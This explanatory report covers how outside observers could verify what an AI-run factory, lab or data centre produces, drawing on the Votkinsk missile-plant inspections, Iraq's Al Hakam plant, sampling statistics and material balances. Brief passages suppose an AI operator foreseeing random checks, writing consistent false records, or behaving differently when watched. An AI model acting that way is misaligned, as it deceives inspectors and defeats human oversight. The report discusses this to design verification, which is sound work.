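# Verifying what an AI-run facility produces, and what observers placed there during handover can find out

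## What an AI-run facility is and what checking its output involves

An AI-run facility is a factory, laboratory or data centre in which AI systems schedule production, control the machines and keep the records, with few or no human staff. Checking its output means finding out, from outside, whether the site makes what its owner says it makes. Arms inspectors have checked this at missile and nuclear plants for decades, and drug regulators routinely check it at medicine factories. Their methods rely heavily on workers who can answer questions, managers who sign the records, and a staff large enough that secrets tend to leak. An AI-run facility lacks most of that evidence, and the same system that runs the machines also records what they did.

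In this report, the owner is the state or company that answers for the site and makes claims about it. The operator runs the site day to day, and may be a human staff or an AI system. An observer is a person stationed at the site by a party other than the owner; someone who only comes and goes is a visiting inspector. Handover is the period when a new operator, here usually an AI system, takes over running the site from its builders or human staff. A declaration is the owner's statement of what the site contains, takes in and produces. Undeclared production is any output missing from the declaration, whether it comes from the declared site or elsewhere.

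### How far real sites have come

Few real sites, if any, meet the whole definition. Factories have gone furthest in operating without workers on the floor, while laboratories have gone furthest in letting software choose the next step.

A "dark factory" is a plant with so few people inside that it can run with the lights off. Wu and Hong (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report from such plants for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describe a machine-tool works in Shenyang where driverless carts bring workpieces to more than ten large machining centres and robot arms clamp them in place. A section head told them that one worker used to mind one or two machines and load them by hand, and that the automated lines had raised productivity by 50%. But a factory floor without workers is not necessarily run by AI. The only job the reporters attribute specifically to AI algorithms in the Shenyang plant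 is sounding an alarm at open flames and cigarettes. At an ore plant of the steelmaker Ansteel, robots patrol and clean around two large mills, but human staff control the entire process from a room two kilometres away. Wu and Hong also give national totals (more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, 15 in the top grade) but do not say how many run unstaffed.

Xiaomi's phone plant at Changping, in Beijing, comes closer. According to La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados*, a newspaper survey of dark factories, nobody works inside the production area, and technicians and software developers supervise from a control room outside it. The newspaper gives a capacity of ten million phones a year and a pace of about one phone per second, round the clock. An inspector would start with the discrepancy between these figures, since one phone per second would make about 31.5 million a year. At the Philips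 shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, nine people work alongside 128 robot arms. They check finished goods at random, repair and calibrate the arms, and reprogram the lines for each new model. The robot maker FANUC can run its plant in Yamanashi, Japan, for 30 days without anyone present. Whole car plants of this kind are still only in business plans, for around 2030, according to iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*.

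Laboratories hand over more of the judgement to software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which software models what past results have shown, selects the next experiment, runs it on automated equipment and uses the new results to choose again. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that one research group has built seven such laboratories, and that the equipment in one of its projects tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry has 60,000 square feet of floor, over 80 major instruments and mobile robots that carry samples between stations.

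People still set the limits on what the AI does. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an AI agent submit measurement jobs, interpret the data, flag failed experiments and rank a set of oxidants within limits that humans had fixed for the campaign. People also step in when something breaks. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) rates robust recovery from faults as still immature and reserves human oversight for high-risk actions. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) credits one materials laboratory, A-Lab, with running its scientific loop without human supervision, but rejects that level of autonomy for national facilities with many users, where it judges the operational risk unacceptable.

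In a data centre, software already assigns jobs to machines and writes the logs, so the day-to-day running is largely automatic. People install and replace the hardware, guard the building and decide what to compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues trace AI development to data, algorithms and computing hardware. They note that humans still do or guide the labour behind all three, but expect the human share to shrink. A data centre's product is computation, which, unlike a factory's goods, does not have to be physically shipped out.

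### Whether a declaration is correct, and whether it is complete

Suppose an owner declares forty machines and 200 tonnes of feedstock a month. An observer can count the machines and weigh the deliveries, and if the numbers agree, the declaration is correct. It may still be incomplete, because the owner could have a forty-first machine behind a partition, make another product at night, or run a second plant in another province. An observer can verify correctness by examining what the owner declared, but verifying completeness means showing that nothing was left out, and there is no limit to the places to look.

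Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof and find three ways in which inspectors cope with it. Inspectors base their work on declared sites, where the claims are concrete and finite in number. In parallel, they search for omissions and contradictions. They also use any key input whose total quantity they know. If a site draws 100 units of electricity and checked production accounts for 97, then undeclared production can use at most three. This third method is unusually valuable because it puts an upper limit on cheating without anyone having to find it. It fails if the total is wrong, for instance because the owner has a supply that nobody knows about. Harack and colleagues raise that objection for computer chips.

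Nuclear inspection shows how different verifying what a state has declared can be from establishing that it has declared everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. In 2024 it had comprehensive agreements in force with 182 states, and 137 of them had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of those 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, with the same agreements in force, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The European Union told the agency's board in 2026 that it regards additional protocols as indispensable to any assurance that undeclared material is absent, according to a statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

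The agency learned this after its earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Iraq came close to having a weapon while inspections were going on. Inspectors now also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies and visit suspect sites, and Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system. That is encouraging, although there could have been violations that nobody detected.

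AI operation probably makes completeness even harder to verify, because a hidden production line may need only a handful of people who know about it. In a staffed plant, the line would need workers, any of whom might talk to a journalist or a foreign government. More searching would help, but owners resist it because observers who can go anywhere on the site also see things unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues treat this tension between transparency and security as the central political obstacle for some agreements. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets observers in under rules that hide irrelevant secrets, for example by shrouding equipment.

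### What an observer can do during handover

Handover gives observers an unusual chance to inspect the facility, because the site is partly open, the machines are idle for long stretches, and the people who know it best have not yet left.

An observer can trace pipes and cables from end to end before panels and insulation cover them. A branch that leads to a room missing from the drawings is easy to see at this stage, but finding it later may require demolition. The observer can also easily count machines and record their serial numbers while they are idle. Once the plant runs, safety barriers keep people away from moving robots, and the owner can refuse a shutdown because of the cost. Sensors need to be calibrated before their readings pass through the operator's software, against a reference the observer brings, such as a known weight or a measured flow. Cabinets, valves and spare openings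 also need to be sealed early, because a seal shows only that nobody has opened them since the observer attached it.

In a reference run, the site makes its declared product while the observer records how much material and power each unit takes, how long each step lasts and how much waste comes out. She needs this baseline to recognize abnormal production later. For example, if the site uses twice the power one month for the same declared output, the difference needs to be explained.

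Of the sources of evidence, interviews are available for the shortest time. Departing staff know which line never worked, which store room has a second door and what the plant made before. After they leave they scatter, and no colleagues remain to be interviewed in their place. An AI system can answer questions, but its answers are also output from the system being inspected.

All of this goes into the baseline, the record of layout, equipment, stocks and normal readings that the observer uses to judge later changes. The baseline stays useful as long as there is continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record from seals, cameras or people that nothing relevant has changed since the last check. If there is a gap in that record, the observer has to rebuild the baseline while the plant is running, without most of the advantages of handover.

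It is unclear how useful this baseline would be. The owner knows that observers are coming and can install the extra machine after they leave. Flexible robots are a deeper problem. The nine people at Drachten reprogram the lines for each new shaver, and an AI operator could do the same through software, perhaps overnight, without moving any pipes. A baseline therefore shows what a site could make, and how much of it, better than it shows what the site is making this week. To learn what the site is currently making, observers need evidence that keeps arriving after handover.

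### The evidence at any site, and who produces it

Whatever a site makes, the evidence comes from five places. They differ in how much of it an AI operator produces itself.

| Evidence | Who produces it at an AI-run facility | What gives it weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goods leaving | The operator makes and packs them | An observer at every exit can weigh, count and open them |
| Materials and energy entering | Suppliers and the power company, which keep their own books | The observer can get the figures without asking the operator |
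| Instruments | The operator, wherever its software collects the readings | Authentication: the observer can show that a reading is genuine |
| Records | The operator, entirely | A match with something the operator does not control |
| People | Remote technicians, suppliers, former staff | They may know things the owner would prefer to hide |

Of all the evidence a facility produces, records lose the most value when an AI runs it. In a staffed plant, the purchasing clerk, the shift leader and the repair crew each keep their own records, so a forger has to make them all match, and auditors look for the small contradictions that remain. An AI operator may write all of these records from a single database, so false records can be perfectly consistent, and agreement among the site's own documents then proves very little. Laboratory scientists already want traceable measurements, calibrations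 and sample histories because one false observation can distort later decisions, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* points out. An outside party can use these records too, but only where they can be checked against something physical that the party has measured.

Two techniques follow from the table, and later cases test both. A material balance compares what came in with what went out and what is still in stock, so a hidden product shows up as missing material. An authenticated instrument remains useful to the observer even when the owner has access to it.

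### How much random checks can establish

No observer can open every crate, so most inspection is sampling. Let f be the share of bad items in a large stock, where "bad" means anything that contradicts the declaration. One random check hits a good item with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, n of them all hit good items with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad item is what remains:

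1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of items are bad, checking 20 randomly chosen items will find at least one bad one about 64% of the time, and checking 59 will do so about 95% of the time. If only 1% are bad, a 95% chance of finding one requires checking about 300.

If all n checks come back clean, the upper limit on f at 95% confidence is the value at which so clean a result would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. This means n clean checks give 95% confidence that the bad share is below roughly 3/n. The approximation errs on the cautious side. For n = 10 it gives 30%, where the exact figure is 26%, and by n = 60 the two nearly coincide.

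If 300 checks at a plant that makes ten million units a year find nothing wrong, 1% of the units, or 100,000, could still be bad. That may not matter for phones, but it would for weapon components. The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every bad item they check. If they spot only half, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the checks are random. An operator that knows in advance which items the observer will pick can put the bad ones elsewhere, and the chance of catching it is then zero for any n. If the operator can foresee 270 of 300 checks, only 30 are informative, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%. An AI operator is well placed to exploit this, since it may control the doors and cameras, and so know where the observer is, and may run the automated store that fetches the item she asks for. It may also behave differently when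 it can tell that someone is watching, a problem that also arises for evaluators inside AI companies.

Part of this problem has a remedy. The operator first commits to a numbered list of items. The observer then draws numbers from a source the operator cannot see, and identifies each item by a tag or seal she attached earlier. But even a perfect draw tests only whether the listed items are what the owner claims, and cannot detect a crate that was never on the list. The 3/n rule therefore supports conclusions about the list's correctness but not its completeness.

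### What is on the public record

As of October 2026, no inspection of an AI-run weapons plant or industrial plant is on public record. The nearest case is a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected over three days in October 2025. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told investigators that she had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, the templates that a plant follows for each batch. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents. The firm had also sold drugs without first validating its process, and the owner said the AI agent had never told her the law required it. The letter appears to be the first to explicitly address AI use in drug manufacturing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals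 new scrutiny for manufacturers*. In that article, a regulatory lawyer attributed the trouble to replacing people with software.

People still ran that plant, and the AI wrote templates, not logs of output, so the case is only loosely related to verifying what an AI-run facility produces. The way investigators got their information is still suggestive. The owner told them about the AI's role, and they found insects and leaves by entering the building. Investigators could still enter an AI-run site, but there might be nobody there to tell them how AI was used.

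There is no direct precedent, so the evidence comes from places that faced part of the problem. At the Votkinsk and Magna missile plants, resident inspectors watched what left the gates. The owner of Al Hakam in Iraq lied about the purpose of the whole plant. At Rokkasho in Japan, inspectors had their instruments built in before start-up, which is the opportunity that handover offers. In Iran's centrifuge plants, inspectors had to deal with falsified readings and, later, the loss of cameras. Customers of the Bayview vaccine plant had their own staff on site. People ran all of these plants, and inspectors learned some things by talking to them, so methods that worked there may have relied partly on a source that an AI-run facility would lack. The outside evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI work directly among AI systems, but in companies rather than factories. Only two proposals, one for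 data centres and one for monitored factory zones, address AI-run sites themselves, and neither has the track record of the older cases.

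## Resident inspectors at the Votkinsk and Magna missile plants

For more than 20 years, American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk missile plant in the Ural Mountains and checked what came out of it. This method, called portal monitoring, involves checking everything that enters or leaves through a site's gates without going inside. In principle, it works the same way whether people or AI run the machines inside, and later proposals apply it to AI data centres and AI-run factories.

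The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let each side station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Neither country had accepted permanent inspection of an arms plant before, as Harahan recounts in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

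The first teams arrived at both plants on 2 July 1988. The Americans began patrolling that day, while the Soviets waited until 5 July out of respect for the American national holiday. The 13-year limit ran out in 2001, and Russian inspectors left Utah that year, according to RIA Novosti (2009). The Americans stayed on at Votkinsk under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The last of them left on 4 December 2009, as AFP reported in *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009).

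Under START, the inspectors instead counted permitted mobile missiles as they left the plant. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that this guarded against a secret build-up of weapons that are very hard to find once they are in the field. Brookings' *The End of START* says the inspectors kept a good count. According to a Russian press article, translated in Watching America's *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), they also noted a new missile's serial number at the gate and could then announce a visit to the military unit that was supposed to have it. If that is right, the serial numbers recorded at the gate also gave inspectors a starting point for checks elsewhere.

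### A permitted missile that resembled a banned one

Votkinsk went on making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not cover. Its first stage, launch canister and railcar resembled those of the SS-20, according to Harahan. The missiles differed inside the canister, where the SS-25 had three stages instead of the SS-20's two, and a second stage 3.07 metres long instead of 2.87. American officials worried that the plant could ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister and that nobody watching from outside would notice.

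In *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*, Ritter (2019) writes that the Soviets disclosed the resemblance only in November 1987, weeks before the signing, so technical experts had to settle most of the details of gate monitoring afterwards. Ritter, who belonged to the advance team at Votkinsk, remembers the second stages as nearly identical, but Harahan's version is more plausible because the Americans later distinguished the missiles by measuring the second stage.

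Magna was much simpler to monitor than Votkinsk. Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors there in June 1987, and the United States offered the plant mainly for reciprocity. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet inspectors watched them all, and used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check any cargo that the Americans declared to be at least as large as a Pershing II first stage (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across). They had the right to install an X-ray system but chose not to, and they had little need for one because no permitted item leaving the plant resembled a banned one.

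### From the declaration to the open canister

A gate check is worthless if goods can leave another way. The treaty therefore allowed the plant one main portal and no more than two other exits, which the inspectors could fit with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency. At Votkinsk the Americans also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. The inspection protocol in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) then lays down what happens to a shipment:

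1. Before a shipment reaches the portal, the host declares whether it is large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and whether it actually holds a missile of that size.
2. The inspectors may weigh and measure any vehicle on its way out. If it is too small or too light, it leaves without further inspection.
3. If the vehicle is big enough but the host has declared no missile, the inspectors may look inside. The host has to prove that any large container or covered object they find there is not a banned missile.
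4. If the host has declared a missile, the inspectors may weigh and measure its canister from outside and take an image of the contents.
5. Eight times per calendar year, the inspectors may have the host open the front end of a canister. They measure the stages inside, but the missile stays where it is.

To image the missiles, the Americans brought CargoScan, a large X-ray machine housed in its own building beside the track. A cable pulled the railcar through, and the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The Americans also needed baseline measurements of a real SS-20, so the two governments agreed that inspectors could, one time only, weigh and measure one stage of each type at a site where the Soviets destroyed missiles. Each stage would be chosen at random from a sample of at least 8 to 12.

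Most of the equipment arrived late. Ritter describes inspectors squeezing into railcars with clipboards and measuring tape, and says the control centre for the instruments took nearly ten months to install. The Americans gave up on rail scales because they were too complex and too hard to maintain. CargoScan produced its first images only in late March 1990, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived. Until then, inspectors could see what was in a canister only by opening it. The Votkinsk plant kept shipping missiles while engineers on both sides were still pouring concrete, which is a strong argument for installing instruments before monitoring has to begin.

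### What eight openings a year could detect

If N missiles leave the plant in a year and one is a disguised SS-20, inspectors who open eight canisters at random have an 8/N chance of finding it. The inspectors knew N because their monthly reports recorded every vehicle that the host declared to contain a missile. If N were 80, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of catching a single SS-20 would be 10%. The chance of catching at least one would be about 59% if eight of the 80 were SS-20s, and about 91% if 20 were. A plant that shipped one SS-20 a year for 13 years would have about a 75% chance of being caught at some point.

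These odds look poor for a single missile, but one missile would not have mattered much. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s under the treaty. To rebuild a tenth of that force in one year, the plant would have had to put SS-20s in about 65 of the 80 canisters, and inspectors would almost certainly have found one in their eight openings. The openings were therefore a reasonable deterrent to militarily significant cheating, but only a weak deterrent to building a small reserve slowly.

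These odds hold only if the host cannot predict which canisters the inspectors will open, and the annual quota made that harder to guarantee. Once the inspectors had used all eight openings, the host knew they would open no more canisters until January, so the inspectors had good reason to save at least one opening until the end of December.

CargoScan could examine every declared missile, so inspectors did not have to rely on a sample. Detecting a violation depended on whether the image reliably showed a 20-centimetre difference in the second stage, and on whether the host let the railcar into the scanner.

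### The dispute of March 1990

In early 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready for use, but the Soviets disagreed. According to Harahan, they objected to the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, explains in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that Soviet officials worried about how such powerful X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal.

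On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, and the site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan. The Soviets refused to move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days. An American newspaper column claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors, but Lifflander remembers the guards putting their rifles on the floor while everyone threw a football around.

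On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving immediately and that more would follow without being scanned. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States a treaty right. He ordered photographs and asked the hosts to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors saw three stages by flashlight, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. Two more missiles left the same day, and the inspectors checked those railcars by hand but could not scan them.

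Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and each government sent a delegation to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan serve its purpose under the treaty. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. According to Lifflander, the American side classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

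The two unscanned missiles were probably a minor loss. Every missile since July 1988 had left without a scan, so the Americans knew roughly as much about these two as about most of the others. The precedent was more serious, because the host alone had decided that a check would not take place. Opening the canister worked because it needed no new equipment and both sides had already accepted the procedure. Any gate system that relies on one complex instrument should have a crude fallback such as opening the container.

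### What the gate could not show

With CargoScan running and the fence under patrol, the inspectors could be fairly confident that no assembled SS-20 was leaving through the Votkinsk gate. The treaty also banned production, but the inspectors could establish much less about that because they had no right to enter the plant. If workers had assembled an SS-20 and stored it inside, the inspectors would have had nothing to measure.

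The size limits left a smaller gap. In May 1988 the Soviets promised that nothing as large as an SS-20 without its front section, but smaller than an SS-20 canister, would leave the plant. In exchange, the Americans agreed not to inspect any shipment smaller than the canister. Read literally, the agreement allowed a single missile stage to leave uninspected, and a hidden workshop elsewhere could have assembled the stages. The gate check therefore covered finished missiles much more than parts.

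The resident inspectors also learned nothing about other factories. The treaty partly filled this gap by letting American teams visit 130 declared Soviet missile sites and facilities in the summer of 1988, and later return to declared sites at short notice. But General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, cautioned in an interview that it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". The United States would have had to rely on satellites and spies to find a second production line at an undeclared site.

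### What the inspectors learned by living there

The inspectors had few chances to look around. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the Americans at Votkinsk in February 1991, describes 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. They had to request any outing 24 hours ahead, the hosts often refused, and an escort always came along. Much of the work consisted of 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, monitoring the traffic.

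The inspectors still learned a good deal. Sanders worked with Russian medical staff to plan the team's care, and studied their system as she did. Lifflander knew that the plant's former director had recently killed himself, that the whole town depended on the factory for its living, and that the Defence Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries. During the March dispute, the Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would contribute. The Soviet ministry had also hired young language graduates to work with the inspectors, and at least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

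In Utah the Soviet inspectors gave talks to service clubs and community groups and went to sports events, though the Americans did not allow visits to private homes. Inspectors learned mostly about everyday life from such contact, and little about missile design, but some of what they learned was useful for verification. For example, the fines gave the Votkinsk plant an innocent reason to hurry the railcars out on 9 March, and the Americans could weigh this against their suspicion that the plant had something to hide.

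### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines the tension between transparency and security, building on earlier work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. States need enough transparency to detect cheating, but the same information can help a rival in a war. If the necessary checks reveal too much, states may prefer an arms race to an agreement. The worry was realistic, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted.

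The article argues that the trade-off is less severe when a monitoring tool gives "demonstrable control" over information, meaning the inspected side can limit what the tool collects and can see that the limit holds. A tape measure does this almost perfectly, because the escort beside it reads the same number as the inspector. CargoScan was much harder to trust, because an X-ray image good enough to measure the second stage might also show how the missile was built, and the Americans could study a stored tape at leisure. This may partly explain why inspectors used the tape measure from the start while the scanner took so long, although the scanner was also harder to build.

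The agreed rules addressed the problem by limiting both the equipment and the people. The instruments stood outside the plant's perimeter, and the inspectors could image only shipments that the host had declared to contain missiles. When they opened a canister, they saw the missile only from the front end. The protocol, in the version published by the Federation of American Scientists, also let the hosts examine all equipment as it entered the country and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. Stored equipment stayed behind a lock that needed a key from each side. Each government could reject individual inspectors from the other's list. With permission, inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure.

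Other rules protected the inspectors from the host. The host could not interfere with the installed equipment, and the inspectors could add devices to authenticate its data. Their living quarters and papers had diplomatic protection, so the host could not search either. Without such rules, a host could easily use limits on what inspectors may see to control what they find.

The arrangement ended for political reasons more than technical ones. After 2001 Russia had no inspectors at an American plant, and it insisted that the next treaty not allow foreign monitors on its territory, as The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported. The Bush administration had apparently conceded the point in November 2008, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009). Republicans in Washington warned that the inspectors' departure would cripple the policing of Russian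 reductions, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The successor treaty, New START, had no continuous monitoring at missile plants, so the owner's declaration was the only routine step that remained at the gate. Each side only had to notify the other within 48 hours when a missile or other item covered by the treaty left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

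### Which steps depended on human hosts

An AI operator could take over several of the hosts' tasks with little loss to verification. It could send the declaration before each shipment, since the inspectors treated that only as a claim to test. Robots could move a railcar into the scanner or take the lid off a canister. The inspectors patrolled, watched and measured for themselves, and would not need human staff inside the plant to do so.

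Other steps relied on people who could answer for the owner. Someone from each side signed every measurement, so neither side could easily dispute it later. When the inspectors found something ambiguous, they asked their escort, and the host had to clear it up. Soviet engineers laid the foundations for the scanner and built the inspectors' houses. The owner of an AI-run facility could still send escorts and engineers from outside, but they might know little about what the AI system was doing and have to relay its explanations.

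The way the March dispute was settled would be the hardest part to reproduce. It ended because officials who understood the scanner could negotiate for five days and then change how the plant operated. The Americans also had some idea why their hosts were in a hurry, because the hosts had told them about the fines. If a shipment left an AI-run facility unscanned, observers at the gate would still see it go, but they might know nobody inside well enough to ask why.

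## The Al Hakam plant in Iraq, which claimed to make animal feed

In April 1994 a team of 21 United Nations inspectors toured 30 biological sites in Iraq, including Al Hakam, which Iraq had declared to be an animal feed plant. The team concluded in its internal report that Iraq could not use Al Hakam to make biological weapons because the plant lacked proper containment, the sealed rooms and filtered air that stop germs from escaping. But Al Hakam had already made thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin for weapons.

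*Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) takes this account from a book by Tim Trevan, a former official of UNSCOM, the commission that the UN created in 1991 to disarm Iraq. According to Trevan, the team also cleared a veterinary vaccine plant called al Kindi and a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dora, and thought that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological work. Some team members and UNSCOM's analysts were furious. Their anger was justified, because al Kindi had supplied Al Hakam's main production line and Al Dora had itself made botulinum toxin.

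Iraq lied about what the whole Al Hakam plant was for, whereas at Votkinsk both governments knew that the plant made missiles and argued only about which missile was in the canister. Inspectors eventually exposed Iraq's lie, mostly by asking where the raw materials had gone. The same kind of reasoning later contributed to a serious false alarm.

### Secret production before 1991

Iraq decided in March 1988 to build Al Hakam, according to the *Compendium*, a history of Iraq's weapons programme by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM. Iraq kept the plant secret largely by equipping it from other Iraqi sites, which left few foreign orders that anyone could trace to it. Engineers moved a 450-litre fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, from a protein plant at Al Taji, and took a complete vaccine line from al Kindi.

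Iraq disguised the orders it did place. It bought through a Ministry of Trade office whose staff belonged to the weapons organisation, and a January 1986 directive described this office as "the civilian cover". When Iraq tried to buy 5,000-litre fermenters from a European company, it gave a nearby petrochemical complex as the delivery address, because a plant making protein from oil products would have seemed natural there. The company could not get an export licence and cancelled the order at the end of 1989.

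By Iraq's later account, the programme made about 13,600 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin at Al Hakam between early 1989 and August 1990. It also made about 8,400 litres of concentrated anthrax spores, nearly all of them at Al Hakam in the second half of 1990. Almost 60 people worked there by 1991.

After the Gulf War, Iraq's leaders chose to hide the programme. Staff secretly destroyed the agents, the weapons and most of the records, although the UN had required Iraq to destroy such weapons under international supervision. By the time the first biological weapons inspectors arrived in August 1991, the staff had cleaned up and rehearsed a cover story.

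### A cover story that became partly true

In May 1991 Iraq declared that Al Hakam would produce vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from yeast or other microbes. It then converted the plant to roughly that use. Tankers brought waste from breweries, and the staff extracted and dried the yeast. They made 4.4 tonnes of feed in the last three months of 1992, 9.8 tonnes in 1993 and 6.1 tonnes in the first eleven months of 1994. From 1993 they also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of an insecticide powder based on *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills caterpillars. By the end of 1995 Al Hakam employed 210 people.

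Neither the UN inspectors nor the Americans who searched Iraq after 2003 found evidence that the plant made weapons agents after 1991. Observers posted at its gate in 1993, weighing every truck as the Americans did at Votkinsk, would therefore have seen beer waste going in and feed and insecticide coming out. They could have stayed for years without finding undeclared production, while Iraq lied about the plant's past and why it wanted to keep it.

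UNMOVIC concluded that the cover story was meant to save the buildings and equipment from destruction and to keep the staff in practice. The insecticide suited this purpose especially well because its bacterium forms spores, as anthrax does, and a plant can switch from one to the other with minor changes to the process. Such a plant is dual-use, meaning its equipment can serve both civilian and military purposes, so inspectors who check its current output learn little about what the owner could make next month.

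### What the 1994 team saw and why it misjudged it

The first inspectors to visit Al Hakam, in September and October 1991, had been more suspicious. They noted several odd features and thought Iraq might have planned the plant as the next stage of a weapons programme. They were right about the plant's purpose, but the weapons work there had already begun.

The 1994 team was right that containment was poor. It fell well below the standard of a modern laboratory for dangerous germs. The main production shed had ordinary ventilators and window air conditioners. The animal house had glass doors to the outside, and its exhaust air blew unfiltered towards a car park.

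But Iraq had designed the research building and the animal house to be much safer, with filters on incoming and outgoing air and lower pressure indoors so that air would leak inwards. Iraq ordered the system abroad but never received it, because the embargo that followed its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 cut off trade. Al Hakam therefore lacked the feature that the 1994 team expected to find in a weapons plant.

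The team apparently also assumed that Iraq would protect its workers if it made such agents. But Iraq was willing to risk their safety, and Al Hakam's product was a liquid, which is probably less dangerous to handle than a dry powder. A lack of containment can count against weapons work only if the work cannot be done without it. Bacteria can be grown without air filters, but they always need nutrients.

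### Features that did not fit a feed plant

The plant made little sense as a business. Rihab Taha, the scientist who ran it, put Iraq's need for single-cell protein at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year, more than 20,000 times what the plant made in 1993. A planned fermenter of 50,000 litres would have supplied about 500 tonnes. The inspectors asked for a commercial justification, but Iraq could not provide one. Most producers elsewhere had already given up making protein from petroleum products, the method Iraq said it wanted to expand.

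The site was also strange for a feed plant. In 1991 it had three separate areas on a tract of three by six kilometres, with a cooled storage bunker partly underground. All the feedstock had to come by truck. The Military Industrialization Commission controlled the plant, although the Ministry of Agriculture would have been a more natural owner. The staff processed brewery yeast in fermenters when simple tanks would have done, which suggested that the fermenters were meant for another product. In May 1995 the plant held more than 400 kilograms of thioglycollate broth, which is unsuitable for making feed. Iraq later declared that it had used this broth to grow the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

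UNSCOM took 27 samples of the plant's insecticide in 1995. Outside laboratories found that most of the dried powder consisted of particles between 1 and 10 microns across, small enough to breathe deep into the lungs. The bacteria in nearly all the samples lacked the gene for the toxin that kills insects. In Iraq's own quality tests that July, the product killed fewer than a quarter of the larvae. Farmers also complained that the fine powder blew away in a cloud.

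Even so, UNMOVIC later found plausible innocent explanations for both laboratory results. The particle size probably came from the clay staff mixed in, and the bacteria may have lost the toxin gene during production. One colony still had the gene. A badly run state factory under sanctions could easily produce poor insecticide without hiding anything.

An infant-formula plant at Abu Ghraib shows that suspicion can be mistaken. Coalition aircraft bombed it in January 1991, and a spokesperson said it made biological weapons. In 2003 UNMOVIC found traces of *Brucella*, which can be used as a weapon, in samples from the salvaged equipment, but the strain matched the bacteria in local milk. The plant had never had fermenters, and UNMOVIC concluded that it had very probably only ever been a milk factory. Odd features are a good reason to look closer, but at Al Hakam they did not establish what the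 plant made.

### The material balance

Written out as an equation, with any recorded use included, a material balance is:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded use and waste − closing stock

The same equation applies to a bomb factory, a phone plant or an AI-run factory. If the result is well above zero, either the owner has used, lost or hidden something without recording it, or one of the figures is wrong. Measurement error alone can produce a gap, as the Rokkasho plant shows.

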